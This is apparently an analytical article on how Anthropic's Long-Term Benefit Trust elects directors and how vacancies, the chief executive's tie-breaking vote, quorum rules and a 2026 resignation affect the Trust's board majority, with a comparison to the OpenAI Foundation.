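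Stubbs's arrival did not satisfy thezvi, who wrote after the October filing that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. According to Kahn's report, he has recently written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI. That subject is not closely related to the control of advanced systems.

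Anthropic's case for a broader group is that AI will affect much more than technology. When it appointed Cuéllar, it pointed to consequences for global health, international security and society as a whole. Each appointment since 2025 has had a rationale of this kind:

- Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Anthropic cited the growing connection between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk.
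- Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic expected him to help it anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.
- Stubbs has led large scientific projects. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following the evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field.

How much this matters depends on the trustees' task. Electing directors requires good judgement of people and enough independence to go against the company's wishes, and a former central banker may have more of both than a machine learning researcher. Trustees could also make up for gaps in their knowledge by choosing a director who understands AI safety. So far they have mostly chosen experienced executives. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Kreps co-founded the data company Confluent. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, does have long experience of bringing potentially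 dangerous products through strict regulation.

The trustees also advise the board and management on decisions about AI's risks, and a lack of technical knowledge is a more serious weakness in that role. A trustee who cannot judge a safety test independently has to rely on an explanation from the company that wants to release the model. Outside advisers could help, but they could not vote on who stays on the board.

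According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's own prospectus includes AI safety in the expertise it expects of trustees, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees serving in October 2026 covered the last three well, but none had made a career in AI safety. They could answer much of the criticism by choosing an AI safety specialist to fill the remaining vacancy.

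### How the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a PBC, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board, whereas Anthropic's Trust elects four of seven directors.

This makes the Foundation's control much less sensitive to vacancies. If one of its appointees resigns, the Foundation chose all the remaining directors, and investors have no directors of their own who could outvote those appointees or force a tie. The Foundation's appointees can still disagree with one another and with the Foundation.

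The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI Group. It held about 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring, and it has more to spend on charitable work when the company's value rises. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable reason to want a higher share price.

The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company began with almost the same members. One exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He sat on the Foundation's board and could attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors would not serve on the company's board.

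Overlapping membership lets Foundation directors who sit on the company's board see the same information as their colleagues and vote there themselves. Anthropic's trustees can do neither. But if the company's board makes a reckless decision, most of the people responsible for replacing its members may have taken part in that decision, whereas Anthropic's trustees would be judging a decision they had no vote in.

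The Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's description of the structure. It is unclear from that description whether other shareholders can also remove them. If they can, investors could dismiss a director who had put safety ahead of revenue, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

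## Counting the votes: majorities, ties and the chief executive's extra vote

The Trust's influence over a board decision depends on how many of its directors are present to vote and how many others oppose them. For simplicity, this section assumes that the directors vote in two blocs, Trust-appointed directors and everyone else. Real votes may not split this way, because all the directors owe the same legal duties and the Trust cannot tell its appointees how to vote. But the assumption is useful because it shows the most the Trust's directors can do without persuading anyone else.

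### When the Trust-appointed directors win on their own

Three numbers are enough to work out the result of an ordinary vote:

- T is the number of board seats the Trust can fill;
- v is the number of those seats that are vacant;
- M is the number of other directors now serving.

The Trust-appointed directors have T − v votes between them. If every serving director attends, T − v + M directors are present, and a motion needs more than half of them:

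T − v > (T − v + M) ÷ 2

Doubling both sides and then subtracting T − v from each gives a simpler rule:

**T − v > M**

When all four Trust seats are filled, the Trust's directors can outvote the other three by voting together. If one of those seats is vacant, they have three votes against three and cannot pass anything alone. Anthropic's board was in this position before the listing. *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*, a German-language news report from stol.it in September 2026, also describes a seven-seat board with one seat empty.

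The Trust's margin is T − v − M, which is only one vote on a full board. An absence from its bloc reduces the margin by one. A Trust-appointed director who votes with the other side reduces it by two, because the bloc loses a vote and its opponents gain one. Likewise, winning over a director from the other side increases the margin by two, so with one Trust seat vacant, a three–three split becomes a four–two majority.

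To keep a majority through one vacancy, the Trust would need at least two more seats than the other shareholders, such as five of eight board seats.

### How the deadlock vote works

Under Delaware's default rule, a tied motion fails, so two blocs of three directors could each stop the other from acting. Anthropic's charter before the listing changed this. The March 2025 version gave each director one vote and the chief executive a second "for the purpose of deciding the Deadlocked Matter". The September 2026 charter also let the chief executive break ties, according to loops.

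The chief executive could use the extra vote only if:

- the board's vote was tied;
- the chief executive was serving as a director at the time;
- the chief executive was disinterested in the matter and had no conflict of interest.

The clause also provided that any reference in the charter or bylaws to a "majority" of the directors meant a majority of the directors' votes, because three directors out of six are only half the directors, even if one of them has an extra vote. Six directors and one deadlock vote make seven votes, so four votes are a majority.

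Suppose Anthropic wants to sign a $20 billion data centre contract, which needs the board's approval because it exceeds the executives' spending limit. The three Trust-appointed directors vote against it, and the other three vote for it. The contract would fail under the default rule, but under Anthropic's charter Dario Amodei could cast a deadlock vote and approve it by four votes to three.

The vacancy therefore left the Trust's bloc with neither a majority nor a reliable way to block proposals. Under the default rule, its three directors could still have blocked proposals they thought dangerous, but the deadlock vote let the chief executive and the two other directors pass them whenever those three agreed.

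If all seven directors vote for or against a motion, they cannot tie because seven is odd. The deadlock vote matters only when a director is absent or abstains.

The extra vote belonged to whoever was chief executive, not to Dario Amodei personally. If the board had replaced him with someone who was not a director, nobody would have had the extra vote, and tied motions would have failed. If it had chosen a Trust-appointed director as chief executive, that director could have broken ties in the Trust's favour.

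#### When the chief executive has a conflict of interest

The chief executive could not cast the deadlock vote on any matter in which he was "not disinterested" or had a conflict of interest. Clear examples would be a vote on his own pay or on a contract between Anthropic and another company he partly owned.

A decision to release a model would probably not qualify. The release might raise the value of the chief executive's Anthropic shares, but other stockholders would benefit in the same way. Under the PBC statute, owning stock is not in itself a conflict. That rule doesn't settle what Anthropic's charter means, but a court would probably take a similar approach. The chief executive would therefore usually keep the extra vote in a dispute between profit and safety, the kind of dispute that led Anthropic to create the Trust.

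Some cases are harder to classify. The Trust-appointed directors might propose an investigation into how the chief executive handled a safety incident, or ask a committee to take over his authority to approve releases. They could argue that he had a personal interest in protecting his reputation or position, and he could reply that these were ordinary questions about how to run the company.

The clause did not assign anyone to decide who was right. A board vote on the question could itself end in a tie. Anthropic names Daniela Amodei as the board's chair in its registration statement, but a chair's ruling would not bind a court. If the directors could not agree, the Delaware Court of Chancery could interpret the charter, though probably not before the company had acted.

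### How absences, abstentions and changes of side affect the result

The table below applies the pre-listing rules to a board with seven authorised seats. It assumes that the quorum is the default four, and that the chief executive has no conflict of interest and votes with the directors outside the Trust's bloc. Each vote count lists the Trust's bloc first.

| Situation | Votes before any deadlock vote | Motion the Trust's bloc supports | Motion the Trust's bloc opposes |
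| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven directors vote with their blocs | 4–3 | Passes | Fails |
| One Trust seat is vacant | 3–3 | Fails | Passes with the deadlock vote |
| All seats are filled, but one Trust-appointed director is absent | 3–3 | Fails | Passes with the deadlock vote |
| All seats are filled, but one Trust-appointed director attends and abstains | 3–3, with one abstention | Fails | Probably fails |
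| All seats are filled, but one Trust-appointed director votes with the other side | 3–4 | Fails | Passes |
| One Trust seat is vacant, and another Trust-appointed director is absent | 2–3 | Fails | Passes |
| One Trust seat is vacant, but one of the other directors votes with the Trust's bloc | 4–2 | Passes | Fails |
| One Trust seat is vacant, and one of the other directors is absent | 3–2 | Passes | Fails |

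An absence has the same immediate effect as a vacancy, although it may last only one meeting. Directors can join by telephone or video, so travel alone should rarely cause an absence. A director who is absent generally cannot send someone else to vote. Delaware law generally requires notice to every director before a special meeting, so the other directors could not secretly arrange one while a Trust-appointed director was away.

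#### Why attending and abstaining can be better than staying away

Suppose all seven seats are filled, four of them by Trust-appointed directors. The other three directors propose the data centre contract. Three of the Trust-appointed directors oppose it, and the fourth is undecided.

If the fourth director stays away, six directors vote and split three to three. The deadlock vote makes it four to three in favour, and the contract passes.

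If the fourth director attends but abstains, seven directors are present. The deadlock vote brings the total to eight votes, so a majority is five. The proposal still has only four and fails.

The result is uncertain because the clause did not mention abstentions. A court might decide that the board was not tied, since only three of the seven directors present had supported the motion. There would then be no deadlock vote, and the contract would still fail. Or the court might let the contract pass, on the grounds that the deadlock vote was meant to settle such cases. Directors could avoid this uncertainty by voting against the contract instead of abstaining.

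#### Directors who have to step aside

Directors with a conflict of interest may have to recuse themselves, meaning that they take no part in the decision. A recused director who leaves the meeting is counted as absent, and one who stays but doesn't vote is counted as abstaining.

This could easily happen on Anthropic's board, because the Trust has chosen people with substantial roles elsewhere. When Chris Liddell joined, Anthropic listed him as a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build fusion power plants. Liddell might have to step aside if Anthropic negotiated to buy electricity from that company. Vas Narasimhan might have to step aside if the board considered a large contract with his company, Novartis.

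Even with all four Trust seats filled, either recusal could leave the board split three to three and let the chief executive decide. With such a small margin, directors' outside commitments matter as well as their views on AI. A recusal among the other directors would increase the Trust's margin.

### Removing the chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees. When Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, he told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

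The Trust could not have forced a dismissal at the time, because it had not yet elected any directors. By 14 April 2026 it had elected four of the seven. If all four had agreed, they could have dismissed Dario Amodei by an ordinary majority vote, even if the other three opposed it. They held this majority for only a few weeks, because one resigned in May.

The resignation left three Trust-appointed directors: Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Suppose they move to dismiss Dario Amodei, and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi oppose them. Dario Amodei has a personal interest in whether he keeps his job, so he has no deadlock vote. But the exception removes only that extra vote, so he can still vote as a director.

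| What the chief executive does | Directors present | For removal | Against removal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes against the motion | 6 | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| Stays in the meeting but abstains | 6 | 3 | 2 | Fails |
| Leaves before the vote or does not attend | 5 | 3 | 2 | Passes |

If he votes, the tie defeats the motion and no deadlock vote is needed. If he attends but abstains, the motion still fails, because three votes are only half of the six directors present. Three votes are enough only if he is absent.

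Directors often leave the room when a board discusses their employment, and lawyers may advise them to do so, but the deadlock clause did not require it. A chief executive who expected to lose would have a strong reason to stay, and could do so unless another rule or a court order prevented him.

The other directors might also ask Daniela Amodei to step aside, because she is his sister. If both stepped aside, the four remaining directors would exactly meet the default quorum, and the motion would pass by three votes to one.

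Persuading Razavi would be a more dependable route for the Trust-appointed directors. Her support would give them four votes to two, enough to win whether or not the chief executive stayed in the room. Razavi represents investors, who might want to replace a chief executive for commercial reasons but could be reluctant to do it over safety.

If the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he would remain a director with one vote unless he resigned or the common shareholders who elected him removed him. Soon after that divisive vote, the board would need a majority to appoint his successor. A successor who was already a director would gain the deadlock vote.

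### Staying away to prevent a quorum

A bloc that expects to lose might refuse to attend, so that too few directors are present for a valid vote. Whether this works depends on the quorum and on how many seats are filled.

The default quorum for a seven-seat board is four, even when one seat is vacant. If all seven directors are serving, the three whom the Trust did not elect cannot prevent a quorum by staying away, because the four Trust-appointed directors can meet without them and pass whatever they like. The four could prevent a quorum, but they would have little reason to, since they have enough votes to win.

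With one Trust seat vacant, either side can stop the board from acting. Whichever bloc stays away, only three directors remain.

This gives the Trust-appointed directors a way to counter the deadlock vote. In the data centre example, if all three attended and voted no, they would lose by four votes to three. If all three stayed away, the board would lack a quorum and could not approve the contract. The chief executive could not use the deadlock vote to make up the quorum, because he gained it only after the board had voted and tied.

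The bylaws can change this calculation by setting a different quorum, as low as three directors on a seven-seat board. The next table shows who could prevent a quorum by staying away together.

| Quorum | All seven directors serving | One Trust seat vacant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Neither bloc | Neither bloc |
| Four (the default) | The Trust's bloc only | Either bloc |
| Five | Either bloc | Either bloc |

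If the quorum were three, the Trust's bloc could not stop the contract by boycotting the meeting, because the other three directors could meet alone and approve it unanimously. If the board could amend the bylaws, the chief executive's side might use the tie-breaking vote to reduce the quorum to three at a meeting that everyone attended. The charter or another agreement could prevent that, but the Trust would need to know about the risk before the meeting.

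#### What limits a boycott

The directors who attend cannot get around a boycott by acting through written consent, because it must be unanimous. But a committee the board has already set up has its own quorum and can keep using its existing powers. A boycott also does not stop executives from releasing a model under authority they already have.

The shareholders who elected the absent directors can intervene. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Class T stock lets the Trust remove its directors as well as elect them, so the trustees could replace appointees who boycotted meetings against the trustees' wishes. If the other three directors were boycotting, the Trust could fill its vacant seat, and its four directors would then make a quorum on their own. The other side could not do the same, because it cannot fill a seat that belongs to the Trust.

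Directors who stay away also take a legal risk. They have a duty to act in the company's interests, and a shareholder could sue if a deliberate boycott caused serious harm. A director who had good reason to think a proposal was dangerous would be in a stronger position than one protecting a friend's job. Even so, attending and voting no would usually be safer if that were enough to defeat the proposal.

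Section 226 of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider who can take over some of the board's powers. The directors must be so divided that the board cannot reach the vote it needs, the division must be causing or threatening irreparable harm to the business, and the stockholders must be unable to end it. That last condition would be hard to meet while the Trust could end the division by filling its own vacant board seat.

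### The 61% rule

Between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added another voting rule to its charter for certain matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, a contract between the company and its investors. For those matters, the board could need the support of either the Electing Preferred Director or "at least 61% of the then serving directors".

The words "then serving" exclude vacant seats from the calculation, unlike the default quorum rule. Even so, the Trust-appointed directors could not reach 61% alone on any of the boards in the table below.

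| Serving directors | Trust-appointed directors | Their share | Directors needed for 61% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five, if the Trust had filled all three of its seats | 3 | 60% | 4 |
| Six, after Liddell joined in February 2026 | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| Seven, after Narasimhan joined in April 2026 | 4 | 57.1% | 5 |
| Six, after the resignation in May 2026 | 3 | 50% | 4 |

The five-member board is partly hypothetical, because at the start of 2026 Anthropic had publicly identified only two directors as the Trust's, Hastings and Jay Kreps, who made up 40% of the board. Still, the threshold closely matched the Trust's full entitlement at the time. Three directors out of five would have met a 60% requirement but missed a 61% requirement by one percentage point.

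In every row of the table, the Trust-appointed directors needed one more vote, either from the Electing Preferred Director, whose support satisfied the rule directly, or from another director, whose vote would take them past 61%. The investors' representative could not approve anything alone, because approval still required an ordinary majority of the board.

The rule could also restrain the founders, because Dario and Daniela Amodei needed Razavi's support or a large majority of the board to do anything that investors had reserved. The rule is therefore best understood as a protection for investors, although it also limited the Trust.

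On a board split three to three, however, the rule disadvantaged the three Trust-appointed directors, who could not approve a reserved matter on their own. If Razavi sided with the Amodeis, her vote satisfied the special requirement and the chief executive's deadlock vote gave them the ordinary majority, so those three could approve a reserved matter, provided he had no conflict of interest.

#### What the September 2026 amendment changed

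Anthropic removed this rule from the charter in September 2026, according to loops, who compared the amended version with earlier ones. This appears to be the only public account of the removal, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently.

The amended charter still gave the Electing Preferred Director some influence over new shares. Issuing certain kinds of stock without that director's approval, for example under a new employee option plan, would trigger provisions protecting existing investors from dilution, the reduction in an investor's percentage stake when a company issues more shares. loops found no other special powers for that director in the charter.

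The Investors' Rights Agreement was not public when loops wrote in October 2026. It was therefore unknown which decisions the 61% rule had covered, and whether investors kept a similar right under the agreement after the company removed the rule from the charter.

The first matters most for dismissing a chief executive. Agreements with venture capital investors often give their board representative a say over large loans, transactions with insiders, and hiring or dismissing senior executives. If Anthropic's agreement covered dismissals, and the charter still contained the 61% rule in April and May 2026, the Trust's four directors could not have removed Dario Amodei on their own, even during the few weeks when they were a majority. They would have needed a fifth director or Razavi's support.

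Investors might have kept their rights even if the rule had been removed from the charter. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the General Corporation Law has expressly allowed a company to promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions without a particular person's approval. If the company had made such a promise, the Trust's bloc could win a board vote, but the company would breach the contract by carrying out the decision. Investors could then seek damages or ask a court to block the action.

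Unless the agreement or another document contained such a restriction, four Trust-appointed directors could decide any matter that needed only an ordinary majority. Some matters needed a larger majority. For example, the charter in force in 2024 required 75% of the board to approve changes to its rules on the Trust.

### Whether the directors would vote as blocs

No divided vote of Anthropic's board appears to be public. The company announces new directors but does not normally disclose how directors vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Trust's appointees have ever voted together against the founders or whether a chief executive has ever used the deadlock vote.

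The absence of reported splits is weak evidence that the directors agree. Boards often discuss a proposal until everyone can accept it, and executives may withdraw one they expect the board to reject. Four Trust-appointed directors could therefore influence a decision without ever winning a four-to-three vote. A chief executive with a deadlock vote could also influence a decision without using it, since the other side would know the likely result of a tie.

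The Trust's directors might not always vote together. The trustees chose them at different times and for different kinds of experience. A former finance executive, a drug company's chief executive and a co-founder of Netflix could read the same safety evidence and disagree about how long to delay a product. On a full board, one dissenting Trust director is enough to defeat the rest if the three directors from outside the Trust's bloc also oppose them.

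Four directors who usually agree can still fail fairly often to produce four votes. If each has a 90% chance of supporting a motion, and they decide independently, the chance that all four support it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Real directors discuss the evidence and influence one another, so this is not a forecast.

The other three directors may not vote together either. Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings and co-founders who run the company, so they have more in common than most directors. Razavi answers to a different group of shareholders and may disagree with the Amodeis about spending, risk or the choice of chief executive. With one Trust seat empty, her vote was often decisive. If she joined the Trust's bloc, it had a majority of four to two, and if she joined the Amodeis, the vote was three to three and the chief executive could break the tie.

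## Vacant seats and resignations: how a majority on paper is lost

Trust-appointed directors outnumbered the others on Anthropic's board for only 38 days, from 14 April to 22 May 2026. Before then, the Trust had not filled enough seats. On 22 May, one of its directors announced that he had left. The Trust could still elect four of the seven directors, but its three remaining appointees could no longer win a vote without support from another director.

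### The board since 2023

The table again treats the board as two blocs and follows loops in counting Chris Liddell as a Trust appointee. The last column assumes that every director attends and that the chief executive has no conflict of interest. The vote counts list the Trust's bloc first.

| Date and event | Seats the Trust could fill | Seats it had filled | Other directors | Bloc that could win an ordinary vote |
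| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023: Anthropic announces the Trust | 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 | Other directors, 0–4 |
| May 2024: Jay Kreps joins and Luke Muehlhauser leaves | At least 1 of 5 | 1 | 3 | Other directors, 1–3 |
| May 2025: Reed Hastings joins | At least 2 of 5 | 2 | 3 | Other directors, 2–3 |
| 13 February 2026: Chris Liddell joins | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 | Other directors, 3–3 with the deadlock vote |
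| 14 April 2026: Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 | 3 | The Trust's bloc, 4–3 |
| 22 May 2026: Kreps announces his departure | 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 | Other directors, 3–3 with the deadlock vote |
| Early November 2026: still no successor | 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 | Other directors, 3–3 with the deadlock vote |

From the start, the Trust had elected fewer directors than it was entitled to. In December 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said the Trust elected "presently one of five seats", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, but it had not yet elected anyone. It filled the seat about eight months after Anthropic announced the Trust, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

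Muehlhauser, who was not a Trust appointee, stepped down at the same time to focus on his work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His departure left four directors on a five-seat board. The fifth seat stayed empty for a year, until the Trust appointed Hastings. Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported his appointment.

The board between May 2025 and February 2026 is harder to interpret. If the Trust already had the right to three of the five seats, that left only two others, yet Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi were all serving. Either the Trust's right to a third seat had not yet taken effect, or one of those three held that seat.

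The second possibility would fit Kingston's later guess that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a Trust appointee. If he is right, Liddell belongs with the non-Trust directors, and the board was still split three to three after Kreps left. But the Trust's three would then have included the company's president, so the Trust would have had less influence than the count suggests. The September 2026 charter gives common shareholders two seats, one for each of the Amodeis, so Daniela Amodei is less likely to have been counted as a Trust appointee on the later board.

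### From majority to tie in 2026

The majority that Anthropic announced on 14 April ended when Kreps stepped down. He announced his departure on LinkedIn on 22 May, almost two years after the company announced his appointment.

His reasons remain unconfirmed. Kingston gave only the date, and loops presumed a conflict of interest but gave no evidence. Neither mentioned a dispute with the company or the trustees.

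The seat was still empty when loops described the board on 7 October, 138 days later, and wrote that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat!" In early November, Financial Express named six directors in an article based on Anthropic's draft prospectus. No successor appears to have been announced since. During the vacancy, the trustees added two new trustees, Ben Bernanke in July and Christopher Stubbs in October.

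Some press coverage still reported the majority after it had been lost. Financial Express wrote that Trust-appointed directors had "gained a majority on the board" with Narasimhan's arrival, just before a list of directors in which they made up only half. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* was more exact in October, when it described a body that "holds the power to appoint a majority".

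#### What the board did during the vacancy

Anthropic amended its charter in September and filed publicly for a listing in October. The board must have approved the amendment while the Trust's directors lacked a majority. There is no public evidence that the directors disagreed about either step.

The other directors could not have made the filing without a Trust-appointed director's signature. Federal securities law requires a majority of a company's board to sign its registration statement, which on Anthropic's board meant at least four directors.

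The vacancy may also have weakened the Trust's protection against changes to its own rules. In 2024, the charter required 75% of the board to approve such changes. If that rule still applied and counted only serving directors, six of seven had to agree before Kreps left, so the three directors outside the Trust's bloc needed support from three of its four members. After he left, five of six were enough, so they needed only two of the bloc's three remaining members. If the rule counted all authorised seats, the vacancy would have strengthened that protection, because all six serving directors would have had to agree.

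#### If a second director left

The directors' other jobs, which cause many recusals, could also cause the next vacancy. Narasimhan runs Novartis, and Anthropic has been moving into drug discovery. It bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million in stock in April 2026, the month he joined the board, and has set up a molecular biology laboratory, according to Financial Express. If Anthropic became a serious competitor of Novartis, or a very large supplier to it, he might have to choose between Novartis and the board.

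His departure would leave two Trust-appointed directors against three others, who could then win ordinary votes without needing the deadlock vote. It would also affect the board's safety and risk committee, whose only members, Reuters reported in October, were Narasimhan and Liddell.

### Who can fill a Trust seat

Section 223 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets the default rules for filling vacancies. If shareholders elected the departing director by a general vote, a majority of all the remaining directors can choose a replacement. If one class of stock elected the director, the choice belongs to a majority of the remaining directors elected by that class, or to the last one if only one is left.

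Under this default, any two of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could choose Kreps's successor. The Amodeis and Razavi would have no say, and the deadlock vote would be irrelevant because the full board would not be voting.

The trustees could also elect someone themselves. Delaware courts have generally allowed shareholders to fill vacancies unless the charter or bylaws take that power away. Section 228 lets shareholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The Trust holds all the Class T stock, so once the trustees agreed on a willing candidate, they could elect that person in an afternoon. If they disliked a successor chosen by the three directors, they could remove that person and elect another.

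Anthropic's charter or bylaws can replace these defaults. As loops reads the September 2026 charter, the empty seat belongs to the Trust, which is responsible for appointing a replacement. loops did not mention a deadline or a fallback if the Trust does nothing, and Section 223 has no deadline either. So the Trust can apparently leave the seat empty indefinitely, though nobody else gains the right to fill it.

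Some start-up charters let the whole board fill any vacancy and give the class of stock that elects the seat only the right to replace the board's choice later. Under such a rule, Anthropic's six directors could have tied over a candidate for Kreps's seat, and the chief executive could have broken the tie. The new director might then have sided with the three directors outside the Trust's bloc, giving them a four-to-three majority until the trustees replaced the new director. Nothing in loops's account suggests that Anthropic has this rule.

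A court is unlikely to help with a single vacancy. Section 223 lets the Court of Chancery order an election only when the serving directors make up less than a majority of the whole board, which on a seven-seat board means three or fewer. Applicants must hold at least 10% of the stock that can vote for the vacant seats, so only the Trust could apply for an election to fill its own seats.

### How a Trust-appointed director can leave

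A vacancy changes the vote only from the day a director leaves office. The end of a term does not normally create a vacancy, because section 141(b) keeps directors in office until a successor replaces them, they resign, or shareholders remove them.

#### Resigning at once

A director can resign at any time by notifying the company in writing. The resignation takes effect on delivery unless it specifies a later date, so the trustees may have no time to prepare. If a trust-appointed director leaves a full board, the trust's 4–3 majority becomes a 3–3 tie.

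#### Resigning from a later date

A resignation can instead take effect on a future date or when a specified event occurs. If Kreps had made his conditional on the election of a successor, he would have kept his vote and the board would have stayed at 4–3 throughout the search. Section 223 also lets directors who resign this way help choose their replacements, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

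The Trust could ask every director it appoints to promise to leave this way, but the promise would not help much if the director had a serious conflict of interest. If Kreps had stayed on but had to step aside from votes about data software, the business of his company Confluent, the Trust would have lost its majority in a vote on a software contract, though not in one on a model release. A director whose conflict affected most of the board's work would have to leave immediately.

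#### Removal by the Trust

When the Trust removes a director, the trustees control the timing. They could use written consents to remove one director and elect another at the same moment, which would keep the board at seven members.

The trustees gain very little by removing a director before they have a replacement. Suppose one of four Trust-appointed directors regularly votes with the other side, so the Trust's bloc loses by 3–4. Removing that director changes the count to 3–3, and the chief executive can then break the tie. The result of an ordinary vote changes only when a successor arrives. A Trust that had not replaced Kreps after five months might hesitate to dismiss a director, which makes removal a weaker threat than it appears.

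#### Removal by other shareholders

Under Section 141(k), only the Trust can vote to remove its directors without cause, but shareholders in general can vote to remove them for cause, such as fraud. A disagreement about a model release would not count as cause. Under the default rules, the removed director's successor would still come from the Trust's side. Delaware law does not let directors remove a fellow director, even by a unanimous vote.

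The Trust's power to remove its directors at will could become less secure after the listing. The same Reuters article reports that the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and their Class F stock no longer exists. By default, shareholders can remove directors of such a board only for cause. If the division includes the Trust's directors, the Trust will need a charter provision that lets it keep removing them without cause.

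### Safeguards against a lost majority

Anthropic or the trustees could reduce the risk in several ways. The table shows the effect each would have had after Kreps left, assuming the other three directors voted together. The fourth column applies the default quorum, because a bloc with enough votes still cannot act if too few directors attend.

| Safeguard | Board after Kreps left | Who could win an ordinary vote | Could the Trust's bloc act if the other three stayed away? |
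| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3–3 | Other directors, with the deadlock vote | No: 3 present, 4 needed |
| A 60-day deadline | 3–3 until 21 July at the latest, then 4–3 | Other directors, then the Trust's bloc | Only after the Trust filled the seat |
| A standby director | 4–3 almost immediately | The Trust's bloc | Yes: 4 present, 4 needed |
| One extra vote for the remaining Trust-appointed directors | 3–3 in people, 4–3 in votes | The Trust's bloc | No: 3 present, 4 needed |
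| Five Trust seats out of eight | 4–3 | The Trust's bloc | No: 4 present, 5 needed |
| Six Trust seats out of nine | 5–3 | The Trust's bloc | Yes: 5 present, 5 needed |

#### A deadline

A deadline limits how long the Trust can leave a seat empty, but the seat is still empty during the search. A 60-day deadline would have been hard to meet, since the Trust took about eight months to fill its first seat. To meet it, the trustees might have appointed someone they barely knew, and then had to remove or tolerate that person.

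The rule would also need to cover missed deadlines. If the right to fill the seat then passed to other shareholders, they would benefit from delay, and the company might have a reason to discourage candidates or slow its checks on them. It would be safer to pass the choice to the remaining Trust-appointed directors, who know the company and already share responsibility for its decisions.

#### A standby director

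The trustees could agree in advance on a candidate to join the board as soon as a seat became vacant. The candidate could not attend board meetings in Kreps's place, so the Trust would have to elect them once he had left.

The trustees could sign a consent in advance that elects a replacement if a director resigns, but section 228 requires such a consent to take effect within 60 days. They would have to keep renewing it or wait and sign on the day of the resignation.

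The main difficulty is finding someone suitable, because the candidate would have to be willing to join the board at short notice and avoid conflicts of interest while waiting, possibly for years and without a vote. Anthropic might also be reluctant to share confidential information with someone who was not yet a director, so the new director could arrive poorly prepared for an urgent decision.

#### A temporary extra vote

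Anthropic's charter could give the remaining Trust-appointed directors one additional vote between them while a Trust seat is empty. In May 2026, that would have immediately given them a majority of four votes to three, so there would have been no tie and no deadlock vote.

The charter would have to specify who casts the extra vote. If it belonged to Hastings, for instance, he would have had two votes and Liddell and Narasimhan one each. Sharing it equally would have been fairer, giving each of them one and a third votes. But if one of them had been absent, the remaining two would have had only two and two-thirds votes, not enough to beat the other three directors.

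An extra vote would also make filling the vacancy less urgent, because the Trust could keep its majority without appointing anyone. If the rule replaced every missing vote and two seats were empty, two of the five remaining directors would cast four votes. Limiting the rule to one extra vote would prevent that, but a second resignation would then return the board to a tie. The other three directors could still prevent a quorum by staying away, because a director with two votes counts as only one person toward the quorum.

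#### A larger margin

With five of eight seats, the Trust would have kept its majority after Kreps resigned, but a second vacancy among its seats would have produced a tie. The board would also have tied if all eight directors were serving and one Trust appointee voted with the other side.

After a single resignation, the other three directors could have stopped the board from acting by staying away, because the default quorum on an eight-seat board is five and the Trust would have had only four directors left. If the Trust had held six of nine seats, one resignation would have left it with five directors, enough to form a quorum and win a vote five to three. But if one of the five had changed sides, the vote would have tied at four to four, and the chief executive could have used the deadlock vote against the Trust's directors. To win despite both a vacancy and a defection, the Trust would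 have needed a still larger margin or a different rule for ties.

Adding Trust seats would reduce the influence of the other directors. They now hold three of seven seats, about 43%, and would hold 37.5% of an eight-seat board or a third of a nine-seat one. Investors who accepted a bare majority for the Trust might object. The trustees would also have to find one or two more directors, and they have already struggled to keep four seats filled.

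#### Suspending the deadlock vote

A smaller change would suspend the deadlock vote while any Trust seat is empty. In May 2026, this would have restored Delaware's default rule for ties, so the Trust's three directors could have blocked new proposals, though not a release that executives already had authority to make. But each side could have blocked the other, so a long vacancy might have kept the board from making decisions the business needed.

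#### Which safeguards the Trust could adopt alone

A standby director would have been the best remedy in May 2026, if the trustees had found a suitable person. That director would have restored both the majority and the quorum, and the trustees could have arranged this without changing the charter, unless the Trust Agreement or the Voting Agreement prevented them. They could also have set themselves a deadline, though it would have been easier to ignore than a binding rule.

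Granting extra votes, adding Trust seats without displacing other directors, and suspending the deadlock vote would probably all require a charter amendment, which the board must first propose. The Trust's four directors together could have met the ordinary threshold for proposing one, although the 75% rule might have required support from the other directors. After Kreps left, the remaining three could not propose even an ordinary amendment without support from Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

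## What a board majority can do about a commercial decision

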